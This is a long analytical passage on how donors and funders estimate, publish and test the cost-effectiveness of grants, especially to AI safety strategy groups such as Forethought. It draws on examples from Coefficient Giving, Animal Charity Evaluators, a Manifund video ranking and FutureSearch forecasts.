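Its historical examples include Katharine McCormick, who paid for the research that led to the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely avoided the subject. Requiring strong evidence might well have ruled the project out. It would also steer money towards the work that needs it least, because ideas with strong evidence and broad support tend to have funding already. In 2016 the funder added that staff who expect to justify every grant in public may avoid grants with complicated reasons behind them.

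These are good reasons not to demand a reliable figure before making a grant. But the approach still depends on an expected value, even if nobody calculates it. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of success. To match the grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths, each success has to prevent 10,000. If the chance is really 1%, each success has to prevent 50,000. A funder with no opinion about either the chance of success or the number of deaths a success would prevent cannot judge which of these risky grants are worth making.

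A funder can correct such opinions only slowly through experience. If each of those 20 grants has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail, compared with 82% if each has a 1% chance. Twenty failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the funder had been too hopeful.

Famous successes help even less, because people rarely write about failed projects. Forethought tells donors that research on neglected topics has a "surprisingly strong track record", and cites early work on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and others. These examples show that such research can matter a great deal. To estimate how often it does, a donor would also need to know how many similar researchers had no influence.

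Coefficient Giving lists some of its own disappointments. It funded research on using gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through wild mosquitoes) to fight malaria. That research has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. It also supported advocates of pandemic preparedness, but the US never authorised most of the proposed funding. Coefficient suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and sometimes treats this as a practical reason to prefer a safer grant. Forethought's donors could apply the same caution to a high-variance bet.

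### What a rough estimate is good for

In comments to GiveWell in 2011, Nick Beckstead defended making rough estimates in fields that have none. He argued that someone who studies the data and then relies on gut feeling has still made an estimate, but one that is harder for others to examine. He thought that even poor estimates could help a funder make an initial decision about which options deserve more attention. Holden Karnofsky replied that GiveWell would keep making rough calculations but give them only a limited role.

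The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, makes a similar argument about choosing which scientific research to fund. Reviewers often assess a proposal's risk and potential value separately and in words. The Federation would have them predict the probability and value of particular outcomes, so that somebody can later check each reviewer's accuracy. This would work in strategy research for events such as a government adopting a proposal, but nobody could check the predicted value in basis points.

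Michael Dickens, who also answered Trazzi, accepted nearly every criticism of such estimates, including that the inputs would be largely invented, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. He still thought the estimates were underrated and wanted people to put more effort into quantifying their beliefs.

As an example, Dickens mentioned his own rough comparison of two ways to make a future superintelligent AI care about animals: conventional animal advocacy and AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare. He warned that the inputs were "extremely made-up". Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the test had cost about a tenth of what Dickens assumed, which makes it look ten times as cost-effective. Kaņepājs could correct the estimate because Dickens had given figures, rather than writing only that the test seemed fairly good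 value.

CAIS said it commissioned its models of research years to help it choose between programmes and to let other organisations see which assumptions they disagreed about and how much those mattered. It did not fully endorse the numbers, and it warned that models leave out things such as what an organisation learns from running a programme.

A model can be useful even if its numbers are far from the truth. For example, CAIS estimated that a hypothetical version of its conference workshop with $75,000 less in prize money would produce 250 research years instead of 360.

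| | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | about 7,000 |
| Extra prize money | $75,000 | 110 | about 1,500 |
| Full workshop | $110,000 | 360 | about 3,300 |

The prize money is much less cost-effective than the rest of the workshop. If CAIS has overestimated the value of all the research tenfold, every figure in the last two columns should be ten times lower, but the comparison still holds. A strategy group could use a rough model in the same way, for example to choose between a longer paper and a briefing for officials, without knowing how much either affects existential risk.

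### How Coefficient uses its estimates

Hickman gives the formula that Coefficient's staff use:

return = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost

If somebody would eventually have done the research anyway, staff count benefits only for the years by which the grant brings the result forward. They assume five years unless they have a reason to choose another number. They may calculate several estimates with different assumptions, but they settle on one best guess for every large grant so that they can compare different areas of work.

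One example resembles strategy research, because its benefits depend on governments using the results. A team wanted about $350,000 to test a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Coefficient reports these assumptions:

- There is a 50% chance that the tests lead to an accepted method.
- Countries with 20% of the problem adopt it.
- Paint causes 5% of lead exposure in poorer countries.
- The scanner removes 32% of the exposure from paint where it is in use.

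Multiplying these gives a 0.16% reduction in the harm from lead, worth about $3.6 billion a year. The staff then gave the scanner's developers 10% of the credit, assumed that the grant brought the method forward by eight years, and claimed 80% of the developers' credit for themselves. That left $2.3 billion, about 6,500 times the cost and well above the minimum of about 2,000 times.

The staff found that the grant would still pass if any one input were at the pessimistic end of its range, but two pessimistic inputs could make it fail. For example, if countries with only 10% of the problem adopt the scanner and its developers deserve only 5% of the credit, the return falls to about 1,600.

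Coefficient also checks some of its predictions. Hickman reports that in an internal review of about 1,000 of them, events that staff gave a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. That is impressive accuracy, but it is accuracy in predicting whether things happen rather than how much good they do.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* deals mostly with global health and wellbeing, where the organisation's methods are most developed, and says only that "similar principles" guide the rest of its work. Even in health, staff may skip a full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model. The published examples cover tuberculosis, lead paint, fundraising and chickens, but not AI.

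Coefficient has a minimum standard for AI grants, which Luke Muehlhauser called "our ROI bar", so he was at least thinking in terms of return on investment. He didn't say what the minimum was or how staff decide whether a group meets it.

Open Philanthropy's older writing on AI also discusses expected value without giving numbers. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that the funder is often unsure whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad in the long run. This uncertainty can lower the goal's expected value so much that the funder does not pursue it, and is one reason it funded research by groups such as GovAI on which goals would help. Grilo (2024), in *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?*, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had not published detailed models of how likely global catastrophes are.

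Speed also matters more now. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and related work in August 2026 alone. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. One $10 million grant, for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Staff time is the main limit on what the funder can achieve, so time spent on an estimate delays other work.

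### Could any result change the decision?

If no plausible result would change what a donor does, the estimate isn't worth making for that decision. Coefficient's estimate for a tuberculosis trial shows how to check this. Staff expected the treatment to be worth $54 billion if it worked and arrived a year sooner, gave it a 40% chance of success, and put the total cost at $7 million. Those figures imply an expected return of about 3,000 times the cost.

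More than a year later, they thought the chance of success was closer to 30%. That change alone would have lowered the return to about 2,300, still above the minimum of about 2,000. They also thought that the grant had saved three years instead of one, but that patients would have to wait ten years longer for the treatment. If tuberculosis continues to decline by 2% a year, the three changes together raise the return to about 5,700. Both returns are above the minimum, so a more careful estimate would not have changed the decision.

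An estimate for strategy research could usually fall on either side of the minimum, but a donor may trust it too little to act on it. The shrinkage formula can show this in advance, because the weight it gives an estimate depends on how much grants vary and how rough the estimate is, not on the result.

If a donor thinks grants vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, and expects the estimate to be wrong by a factor of about 100, the weight on the estimate is only 0.06. A result of 1,000× instead of 100× would raise the corrected median by about 15%, so there is little point in finding out which it is. If the standard deviation is 1.5 and the estimate is likely to be wrong by a factor of only ten, the weight is 0.69 and the same difference multiplies the median by almost five.

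If the result could matter, the donor can compare its value with the cost of the time. An estimate is worth making if:

chance it changes the decision × gain from the change > cost of the time

If an estimate has a 5% chance of changing where a gift goes, and the money would then do 50% more good, the estimate is worth 2.5% of the gift. Forethought's budget implies that a researcher costs about $200 an hour, including overheads, so 20 hours of work costs $4,000.

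Delay costs much more for a Coefficient grantmaker. A new grantmaker there is likely to direct at least $30 million in the first year, or about $17,000 per working hour, so spending 20 hours on an estimate delays about $333,000 of grants. If those grants wait a year and lose 20% of their value, the rate CAIS uses for research, the delay costs about $67,000.

| Who makes the estimate | Time | Cost | Smallest gift that justifies it |
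|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher hired by a donor | 2 hours | $400 | $16,000 |
| Researcher hired by a donor | 20 hours | $4,000 | $160,000 |
| Researcher hired by a donor | 1,000 hours | $200,000 | $8 million |
| Coefficient grantmaker | 20 hours | $67,000 | $2.7 million |

The 5% and the 50% are guesses and should not be the same in every row. If 1,000 hours of work had a 20% chance of changing the decision, that work would be worthwhile for a gift of $2 million. An estimate can also change a decision for the worse, for example through a misplaced decimal point, and the donor should subtract that risk from the gain.

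Even so, the table shows how a private donor and a large funder can reasonably disagree. Someone choosing between Forethought and a similar group for a $1 million gift could sensibly pay for 20 hours of work on an estimate. A Coefficient grantmaker equally unsure about a grant of that size would probably do more good by moving on to the next proposal.

Before paying for 20 hours of work on an estimate, the donor could spend one or two hours on its structure alone. *How valuable are BOTECs* describes a participant in a residency programme who considered organising joint hiring rounds for AI safety groups. The participant multiplied the number of groups by the share of hiring time saved and by an adjustment for skill, and found that each hour of work might save other people 2 to 16 hours. The participant still concluded that the likely impact alone did not justify the project. Another participant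 dropped the same idea and looked directly for candidates for leading groups, which proved a much better use of time.

The participant now recommends a full calculation only for projects that will take more than about 24 hours. Most of the benefit comes before the calculation, from working out where a project's impact would come from. For Forethought, this could mean naming the officials or companies that would have to act on its next paper. If a donor can't think of any, multiplying probabilities will not help. If nearly all the hoped-for benefit depends on one company's decision, the donor's next hour is better spent asking somebody who works there than calculating.

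## Deciding whether to publish the figure

Some organisations make an estimate but keep it private because they doubt the figure or worry that readers will misunderstand it.

### Two estimates for animal charities

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), a non-profit that recommends animal charities to donors, faced this choice in 2015. It was reviewing two groups whose main benefits would probably come more than five years later or depend on many intermediate steps. New Harvest promotes cellular agriculture, which includes growing meat from cells. The Nonhuman Rights Project seeks legal rights for animals such as captive chimpanzees.

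ACE made a back-of-the-envelope estimate for each group. For New Harvest, for example, it considered the chance that the group's work would lead to a company whose product replaced a large share of egg whites. ACE left both figures out of its reviews and did not use them to decide which groups to recommend. It explained why in a post from about December 2015. According to ACE's review *The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP)*, that group became a Standout Charity, a level below ACE's top recommendation, at about the same time.

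One reason was fairness. If a campaign persuades one company to change its policy, other companies may follow. ACE had not estimated this kind of long-term effect for the other charities it reviewed, so publishing estimates for only two groups would have favoured them. Estimating it for every group would have taken a lot of staff time, and ACE thought it understood long-term effects too poorly to use them to tell the best charities apart.

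ACE also suspected that long-term estimates tend to be too high. People who work on animal welfare are used to very large numbers of animals, but they feel overconfident if they put the chance of an outcome below, say, 0.01%. If the true chance is 0.001%, an evaluator who uses 0.01% overestimates the charity's expected impact tenfold. Estimates of short-term work rarely involve such small probabilities, so this bias favours groups with distant, ambitious goals.

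Finally, ACE worried that readers would take the numbers too literally, as they already did with simpler ones. ACE counted moving a hen from a cage to a cage-free barn as 10% as valuable as sparing an animal from farming altogether, although people had suggested values from 0% to 50%. Saulius Simcikas, a reader, thought the resulting totals were misleading. A charity that spared 1,000 animals and freed 10,000 hens from cages would appear to have spared 2,000. The total would be 1,000 at 0% and 6,000 at 50%. He suggested reporting the two groups separately.

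Only the worry about readers is specifically a reason not to publish. An evaluator who avoids tiny probabilities for fear of misjudging them will still misjudge them in private, where fewer people can notice. Leaving out the numbers doesn't correct the mistake either. In *Response to a Recent Critique of Our Research*, ACE later defended recommending the Nonhuman Rights Project by arguing that legal rights for animals are so important that even a slightly better chance of securing them has a high expected value. ACE was multiplying a very large benefit by a very small probability but stated neither number, so a critic can't check whether the probability is ten times too high.

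### What the evaluator does now

In 2016 ACE reported that some readers had used its figures to pick the best of its top charities, although the differences were too small to support that. It began giving ranges the same year. In 2019 it replaced its numerical models with comparisons in words (*Some updates to our charity evaluation process 2019*, 2019). This let it compare charities however slow or indirect their effects were, but ACE warned that the approach could also make it overconfident. In 2024 ACE returned to numerical estimates, given as ranges, and added a written analysis of each charity's theory of change.

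ACE's *Evaluation Criteria* describes the method ACE used in 2025. ACE includes a spreadsheet of its cost-effectiveness estimates in each published review and labels every input with its level of uncertainty. If an input could be wrong by orders of magnitude, ACE reports an intermediate result, such as the number of people reached or research papers published, instead of estimating how much suffering the work prevents.

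Under these rules, ACE would probably still not publish a figure for the suffering that New Harvest might prevent. It would instead give donors a narrower measure and show the calculation. ACE admits that such measures are much less useful for comparing charities, partly because there is no benchmark to judge them against.

### Why AI funders rarely publish

The adviser who told Trazzi that Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates gave no figures. Longview's *Grantmaking* explains that staff consider each grant's cost-effectiveness early in an investigation. If they recommend the grant, the donor receives a written report with the best case against making it and numerical predictions of its main outcomes.

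Austin Chen of Manifund also replied to Trazzi and guessed at why so few estimates are public. He suggested that AI safety work takes a long time to show results and that its value depends heavily on people's background assumptions. In his view, the field is also small enough for opinions about groups to spread by word of mouth. He guessed that few people are good at this kind of analysis, and that anyone who publishes it has to be able to withstand a bad reaction, because they may be criticising people they know.

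Chen also thought that Longview and Coefficient Giving had little to gain from publishing. They would get money either way, and a published estimate could only expose them to criticism. If he is right, the lack of public figures is weak evidence that useful ones are impossible to make. Other donors would get most of the benefit from a published estimate.

In April 2026 a reader asked Chen whether Manifund had published any estimates of its own. Chen pointed to one, a ranking of people who make videos about AI safety, and said that Manifund was not preparing any others.

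### A public ranking of video makers

Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who distributes money through Manifund, had published that ranking in September 2025 as *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They hoped it would be a first step towards a GiveWell for AI safety, and started with videos because data on them was easiest to get. They divided each channel's quality-adjusted viewer minutes by its cost, after subtracting any income from advertising and sponsors. The formula is:

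quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The last three terms are quality scores:

- Qa measures the importance of the audience. It is 1 for an average person and usually between 1 and 10, but could be as high as a billion for an audience of just the US president.
- Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos. A score of 0.5 means that two minutes of the video are worth one minute of his.
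- Qm measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator most wants to spread, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite message.

If 100,000 people each watch a third of a 12-minute video, they watch 400,000 minutes in total. With Qa at 4, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 0.75, the quality-adjusted total is 600,000 minutes, or 200 per dollar if the video cost $3,000.

Good channels typically produced 150 to 300 minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the world's average income to watch videos would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

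Trazzi makes videos himself, and his short TikTok clips scored only 18 in the ranking. Within a day he replied that the ranking had undercounted their viewing time by about a factor of ten. He also disputed the $24,000 cost, because he had worked for only four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week. He recalculated the score as 389.

Abramovitch stood by his treatment of the cost and said it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been making the clips for 13 weeks. He had counted unpaid time for every creator, and argued that otherwise people could produce "gamed" figures by not paying themselves for a while.

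| Estimate for Trazzi's clips | Cost | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $24,000 | 18 |
| Trazzi's recalculation | $8,000 | 389 |
| Trazzi's viewing data with Abramovitch's revised cost | $26,000 | about 120 |

A donor deciding whether to pay for more clips should use Abramovitch's cost, because Trazzi was asking for $2,000 a week to make them. But if Trazzi's viewing data is right, the published figure was still almost seven times too low.

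Miles had missed Abramovitch's messages and saw the estimate only after publication. He calculated that it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. The estimate used a cost of $1 million, but he had received about $300,000 in grants. It also left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid time. Even at that cost, adding the missing viewing time would raise the figure about fourfold.

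Other readers questioned the unit. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, even though the longer video would produce more viewer minutes (240 million instead of 200 million). Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips came first with 217, followed by a channel with 36.

This exchange is good evidence for publishing. Within five days, two creators had supplied information that Abramovitch lacked, and readers had used his data to test another unit. Trazzi also halved one of his own quality scores after Neel Nanda questioned it, so not all the corrections were self-serving.

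It is also evidence for waiting. Trazzi had seen a draft, warned that it lacked important data and offered to help, but he said his offer was refused. Chen answered that waiting for everybody's comments would take too long, since he and Abramovitch together spent only about a quarter of a full-time job on the project. A donor who read the ranking only on the first morning could have rejected the clips because of a bad number.

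Public correction would probably help strategy research less. Trazzi and Miles could look up how long people had watched their videos, but Forethought has no comparable record of how much a paper reduced the risk of a coup. Readers could correct an estimate's costs, or report that an official had decided before the paper appeared, but they would have no data to settle the size of the risk reduction, which is the most important input.

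### Who benefits from the number

Abramovitch remarked that creators generally wanted him to use methods that gave them better numbers. An organisation that estimates the impact of its own work has the same interest and chooses every input itself. ALLFED's model of its own impact, for example, produced a much more favourable estimate than Sempere's version. Organisations also choose whether to publish, and if only those with favourable results do, the published figures will be too high on average, even if everyone calculated honestly.

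A lot of money may depend on the estimate. Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, lost ACE's recommendation in 2025. Faunalytics reports in *The Quiet Power of Research* (2025) that grants from ACE's fund had provided about 15% of its income. ACE was convinced that the group's work was likely to help animals, but thought extra donations to other charities would probably achieve more per dollar. A group in that position has a strong reason to make its next estimate look good.

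An outside evaluator may also have a stake in the result. Trazzi's clips had a Manifund grant, and in the newsletter version of the ranking Chen wrote that Manifund might support more video work. But a group that refuses to publish an estimate still has an interest in looking good. Forethought chooses which achievements and testimonials to show donors, and a sceptical donor can't test a testimonial by changing inputs, as they could with an estimate that shows them.

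### When staff pursue the metric

A published figure can also change what an organisation does. ACE gave the example of measuring a charity's influence on social media by how often people share its posts. The charity could improve its score by posting more cute animal videos, even if the videos did little to change anyone's behaviour.

The video ranking could have a similar effect. Trazzi described a Siliconversations video that was entirely about emailing politicians. It had about 80,000 views and led to about 2,000 emails, more than came from a video on another channel with far more views. A creator trying to maximise viewer minutes would have little reason to make such a video. In strategy research, a score based on citations in government documents could encourage staff to write what officials already want to cite.

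Keeping the figure private only partly solves this problem, because staff will pursue any measure they know their funder uses. Publishing it increases the pressure, since more donors see it, but also lets people like Kaufman object to the measure. It would be safer to use several measures and change them when they start to distort the work.

### Influence that has to stay confidential

Some organisations would do harm by explaining their estimates. ACE found the cost-effectiveness analysis for Legal Impact for Chickens, which brings legal cases on behalf of animals, very promising but too dependent on hypothetical future events. ACE told a reader that it could not go into detail because some of the information was confidential and could undermine the group's impact if made public.

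Strategy research can have the same difficulty. Suppose a research group is privately advising an AI company on how to detect secret loyalties in its models, and thinks there is a 30% chance the company will adopt the group's proposal. Publishing that number would reveal the talks and might end them.

The group could still publish an estimate of its public work alone and state that the figure excludes private advice. That figure might be much too low, but readers could check it. If the total included a secret input, they would have to trust the group about the part that mattered most. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to leave out particular inputs, but it justifies publishing no figure only if nearly all the expected benefit comes from private influence.

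### What readers can do with an open figure

In *ACE Highlight*, ACE argues that publishing estimates lets readers find exactly where they disagree. Without published estimates, a donor comparing charities might have to build a model from scratch.

A reader did find such a point in *Announcing ACE's 2025 charity recommendations* (2025). ACE had given 45% of the weight to a set of academic estimates in which an hour of excruciating pain, such as severe burning, is only about seven times as bad as an hour of much milder pain. The reader thought this ratio was far too low. ACE replied that it had briefly looked at similar changes. These would have given more priority to animals in intense pain, but ACE didn't think they would have changed that year's recommendations. Donors learned that the input was doubtful and that the decision probably did not depend on it.

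Publishing an estimate's inputs also makes mistakes easier to find. GiveWell needed months to obtain the spreadsheet behind the faulty deworming figure, while Trazzi could recalculate his own result within a day.

### Publishing part of it

An organisation that doesn't want to publish a single number can give a range. ACE originally planned to set each end of its ranges by asking how low or high the true value would have to be to surprise its staff. If the low end of one charity's range is above the high end of another's, that is good evidence that the first is more cost-effective.

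But a range can also be narrow because the evaluator left an uncertain input as a single number. ACE's ranges for the Shrimp Welfare Project are narrower than those for other charities, partly because the project can count the shrimp on the farms it works with. But ACE didn't give a range for the most uncertain input, which converts the shrimp's conditions into an amount of suffering. A strategy group could similarly produce a narrow range by varying its costs and using a single number for its effect on existential risk.

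Another option is to publish an open spreadsheet where donors can enter their own values. The group can leave the most disputed input blank, so there is no headline figure to quote. Abramovitch was reluctant to show a combined quality score for each channel because he feared it would cause arguments. Chen added one, and Trazzi objected to receiving 0.1 for TikTok and 0.2 for YouTube. Trazzi's own estimates were 1.0 and 2.7.

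A group can also show its estimate only to serious donors. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers people considering a donation of more than $100,000 a report on the fund's first grants, which went to 18 organisations. An adviser can explain the estimate's weak inputs in person and keep sensitive information private. But this doesn't help smaller donors, and outsiders can't correct any mistakes in the estimate.

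An independent reviewer can partly make up for what a funder does not publish. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) assessed another Longview fund for Giving What We Can. Longview let Townsend see the reasoning behind some of its grants, with some important points anonymised. He recommended the fund but could not publish details of individual grants, and he acknowledged that readers would have to place significant trust in his judgement. He was not fully independent, because Giving What We Can had helped start the fund.

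Outsiders can make their own estimates without private information. Brooks and his colleagues want reviewers on grantmaking.ai to build public track records, so that donors can see whose judgement has been good. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has already published some about AI safety groups. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, it considered 18 funding proposals in the summer of 2026, each at three funding levels. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

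FutureSearch forecast whether two official policy documents would cite new Forethought research as a basis for action by the end of 2028. It put the chance at 12% if a donor gave nothing and 21% if the donor gave the full $2.9 million Forethought was seeking, a gain of about three percentage points per million dollars. The forecast doesn't estimate how much good the citations would do, and FutureSearch warned donors not to rank groups by these gains, because the outcomes it chose for each group differ in importance.

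The probabilities are also uncertain. FutureSearch gave another group, the GPAI Policy Lab, an 11% chance of success without the donor's money, but an ordinary AI agent gave it 28%. The agent had found favourable evidence that FutureSearch missed, such as the chief executive's seat on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law. Nobody will know how either group did until the end of 2028.

FutureSearch did not contact any of the groups before making its forecasts. Forethought has said only that its work doesn't lend itself easily to such estimates, but donors can now see one anyway. If it thinks 12% and 21% are wrong, it could publish its own probabilities for the same outcome and explain the difference.

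## What to give donors in place of an impact figure

In late 2025 Forethought asked donors for $3.9 million to fund its larger budget until June 2027, or $2.4 million to fund only the smaller one. It did not estimate how much good the money would do, but offered a record of influence, praise from well-known people in the field and the backing of two funders. Other groups and funders use thresholds, forecasts or direct comparisons. Donors can learn something from all of these, but need to know how to test them.

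### Claims of influence

Forethought lists other results besides the 80,000 Hours ranking and Ralston's venture fund. According to its donation page, its researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which has more than 100 authors. One of its papers informed a call for fellowship applications by the Future of Life Foundation. An interview with MacAskill on the 80,000 Hours podcast has had 140,000 views on YouTube. Forethought also advises staff at leading AI companies on some of the risks it has described.

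The views show only that people were interested. The safety report would have appeared without Forethought's researchers, so a donor would need to know which passages they changed. The foundation could probably say in one email whether it would have offered the fellowship anyway. The advice to companies may matter most, but Forethought doesn't name the companies or say what they changed. A donor considering a large gift could ask to speak privately with someone who received the advice.

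Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, left a more useful comment on Forethought's Manifund page, writing that Forethought's work was among the biggest influences on his own research and had raised several areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered or prioritised. Perez was describing his own decisions, so a donor can ask him which areas he meant and what he would have studied instead.

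Forethought's examples of successful early research on AI risk suffer from survivorship bias, because the researchers who had no influence have been forgotten. Forethought names four people, including Nick Bostrom. Four successes would be a success rate of one in five if 20 people were doing similar research at the time, but one in 100 if 400 were.

A fairer test would start from a list made before the results were known, such as every paper an institute published in one year, and count how many changed anything. Forethought names the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team as predecessors, and all three would suit such a count. None of them still exists, but that doesn't prove their research failed, since Bostrom ran the first. The results of everyone who worked there would be much better evidence of the odds than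 four famous careers are.

Even a high success rate in the past might not continue. Forethought argues that the path to impact may now be stronger, because people interested in its ideas hold influential jobs in government and AI companies. But few people worked in the field early on, and they may have already found the most important ideas. Neel Nanda called the record of this kind of work "fantastic", but was not confident that it could still have a significant impact.

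### Endorsers who talk to one another

Forethought's donation page carries four testimonials, and Longview and Coefficient Giving have separately endorsed the group. One testimonial comes from a Longview programme officer and another from a former senior adviser at Coefficient, so the six endorsements may not all be independent.

A third comes from Nanda. The page quotes him as saying that Forethought does great work, and notes that the sentence is part of a longer comment. In the full comment on Manifund, Nanda said he had not engaged much with the group's research himself and was giving mainly because it seemed "obviously reasonable". He considered the team extremely capable, and said its work on coups seemed to have had some influence. People he respected, including important people at Anthropic and DeepMind, thought well of Forethought, and Open Philanthropy and Longview had both been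 positive when he asked them. He had also found nothing better to do with his Manifund budget, though he called that a fairly marginal factor.

These are sensible reasons for a busy grantmaker, and Nanda stated them openly. But he relied partly on Longview and Open Philanthropy, so a donor who already knows their opinion should give his support less weight than an independent endorsement.

Independent endorsements can be much stronger evidence than endorsements that repeat one another. Suppose an endorser backs 80% of good groups and 20% of poor ones, and a donor initially thinks a group is equally likely to be good or poor. One endorsement raises the probability that the group is good to 80%, and four independent endorsements raise it above 99%. If three of the four endorsers just repeated what the first told them, the probability stays at 80%. Forethought's case is somewhere in between,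 and a donor can get a better idea of where by asking each endorser what they read, whom they consulted and whether they gave money.

Zvi (2025) warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the most obviously good projects probably have funding already, so well-known groups still looking for money may be the ones other funders turned down. He advises donors to find out why. For Forethought, that means asking why Good Ventures declined to fund it. In the comments on *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's head could not give Good Ventures' reasons, but pointed out that Coefficient had still recommended the group to others. Nanda did not think the reasons were particularly important. A donor could ask Coefficient directly.

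### How little the work has to achieve

A donor who can't estimate a grant's effect can still calculate its break-even value, the smallest effect at which it would be worth its cost:

break-even reduction in risk = cost ÷ price of a basis point

Forethought's smaller budget for 2026 was $4.1 million. The table shows what a year's work has to achieve at four prices. The middle two come from Sempere's valuation of GovAI's work.

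| Price of one basis point | Reduction needed, in basis points | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (the invented AI safety law) | 0.82 | 1 in 12,000 |
| $100 million | 0.041 | 1 in 240,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.0041 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| $20 billion (Open Philanthropy's cautious estimate) | 0.0002 | 1 in 49 million |

Some donors find the middle rows persuasive. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship that destroys nearly all the value of the future. At $100 million per basis point, Forethought's year is worth its cost if it has a 1% chance of lowering that danger from 1% to 0.96%. Many people who have read the coups paper would probably believe it has that chance. They only need to be confident that the effect is larger than the threshold, which doesn't require a precise estimate.

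Others distrust the break-even test because almost any group could pass it. At $100 million per basis point, Forethought needs to achieve a reduction of 1 in 240,000 to break even. Nobody has the experience to tell that from a reduction of 1 in 24 million, which would be worth only a hundredth of the cost. Animal Charity Evaluators described a bias in which smaller probabilities feel overconfident. A donor who credited Forethought with a 0.01% reduction only for that reason would be assuming 24 times the reduction it needs.

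The threshold applies to the net effect, so a paper that might also help a would-be dictator has to do correspondingly more good.

A donor can test their own judgement by applying the same threshold to a $4.1 million project they consider useless. If that project also seems to pass, their intuition about such small numbers is too unreliable to use. A donor who could instead fund the invented law at $5 million per basis point should hold Forethought to that price, which requires 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar as $100 million per basis point does. Someone paying for the extra $1 million in Forethought's larger budget should ask what the three additional researchers would achieve, since the rest of the team will be there anyway. At $100 million per basis point, those three would need to lower the risk by one in a million.

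### Estimates within a worldview

In his reply to Trazzi, Nanda proposed stating assumptions before making an estimate, which would give donors with different worldviews separate figures. He called any estimate that ignored their disagreements "pretty doomed".

The following invented example compares an extra $1 million for Forethought with the same amount for a technical safety group.

| If this is true | Forethought | Technical group |
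|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the danger comes from AI systems with bad goals | 0.002 basis points | 0.05 basis points |
| People who seize power with AI are a major danger too | 0.08 basis points | 0.02 basis points |

A donor who gives each worldview a 50% chance expects 0.041 basis points from Forethought and 0.035 from the technical group. A donor who gives the second worldview only a 20% chance expects about 0.018 from Forethought and 0.044 from the technical group. Forethought is the better choice for anyone who gives the second worldview more than a 44% chance. The two donors can then debate that probability without disputing the other figures in the table.

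Forethought could also divide the cases using a question from one of its own papers, which is whether AI could improve its own software so quickly that progress accelerates dramatically. Serhat, a critic on Manifund, pointed out that estimates of how much research improves computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4. Values at the high end of that range imply this acceleration, while those at the low end don't. Forethought could say how valuable its work would be in each case without deciding which is right.

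The donor should check that the group has included worldviews that make it look bad. Forethought acknowledges that it might be too slow to affect the development of AGI if AGI arrives extremely soon. The table should therefore include a row for very early AGI, in which a paper that takes two years to influence anyone is worth almost nothing. But the table can't include every worldview, because four yes-or-no questions already produce 16, and each needs its own guess about whether anyone will act on the research.

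### Forecasting who will use the research

FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals are about events that donors will be able to observe. The person who wrote its August 2026 post about them disclosed working for the company.

FutureSearch asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside body would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on work the group produced after 1 August 2026. For ControlAI, which campaigns among politicians, this meant getting members of parliament to sign its statements. For Transluce, an AI company or government institute had to document its use of the group's tools in an official test of a model. Brief citations and social media attention did not count. FutureSearch left out proposals that did not suit the question, including some meant to raise public awareness.

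The AI forecaster estimated the chance of success with and without the donor's money. This avoids the common mistake of crediting the money for funded projects' higher success rate. Donors choose projects they expect to succeed, so those projects would succeed more often than others even if the money made no difference. The estimate without the donor's money allows for the possibility that other donors would have funded the project.

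For Forethought, which needs two official policy documents to cite its new research as a basis for action, the chance rises from 12% with no gift to 15% with $500,000 and 21% with $2.9 million. The full gift therefore adds nine percentage points:

$2.9 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ $32 million per expected success

The first $500,000 costs about $17 million per expected success, and the other $2.4 million costs about $40 million per expected success. A donor shouldn't rely much on that difference, because FutureSearch rounded the percentages. The gain from the first $500,000 could be anywhere from two to four percentage points, so the cost per expected success could be anywhere from $12.5 million to $25 million.

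This makes Forethought the most expensive of the 18 groups. Five of them show why that is not a ranking:

| Group | What counts as success | Full request | Chance without and with the money | Cost per expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Two of its outputs adopted by recognised safety groups or institutions | $50,000 | 16%, 26% | $0.5 million |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US listed on its statements | $1 million | 39%, 70% | $3.2 million |
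| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7%, 15% | $5.6 million |
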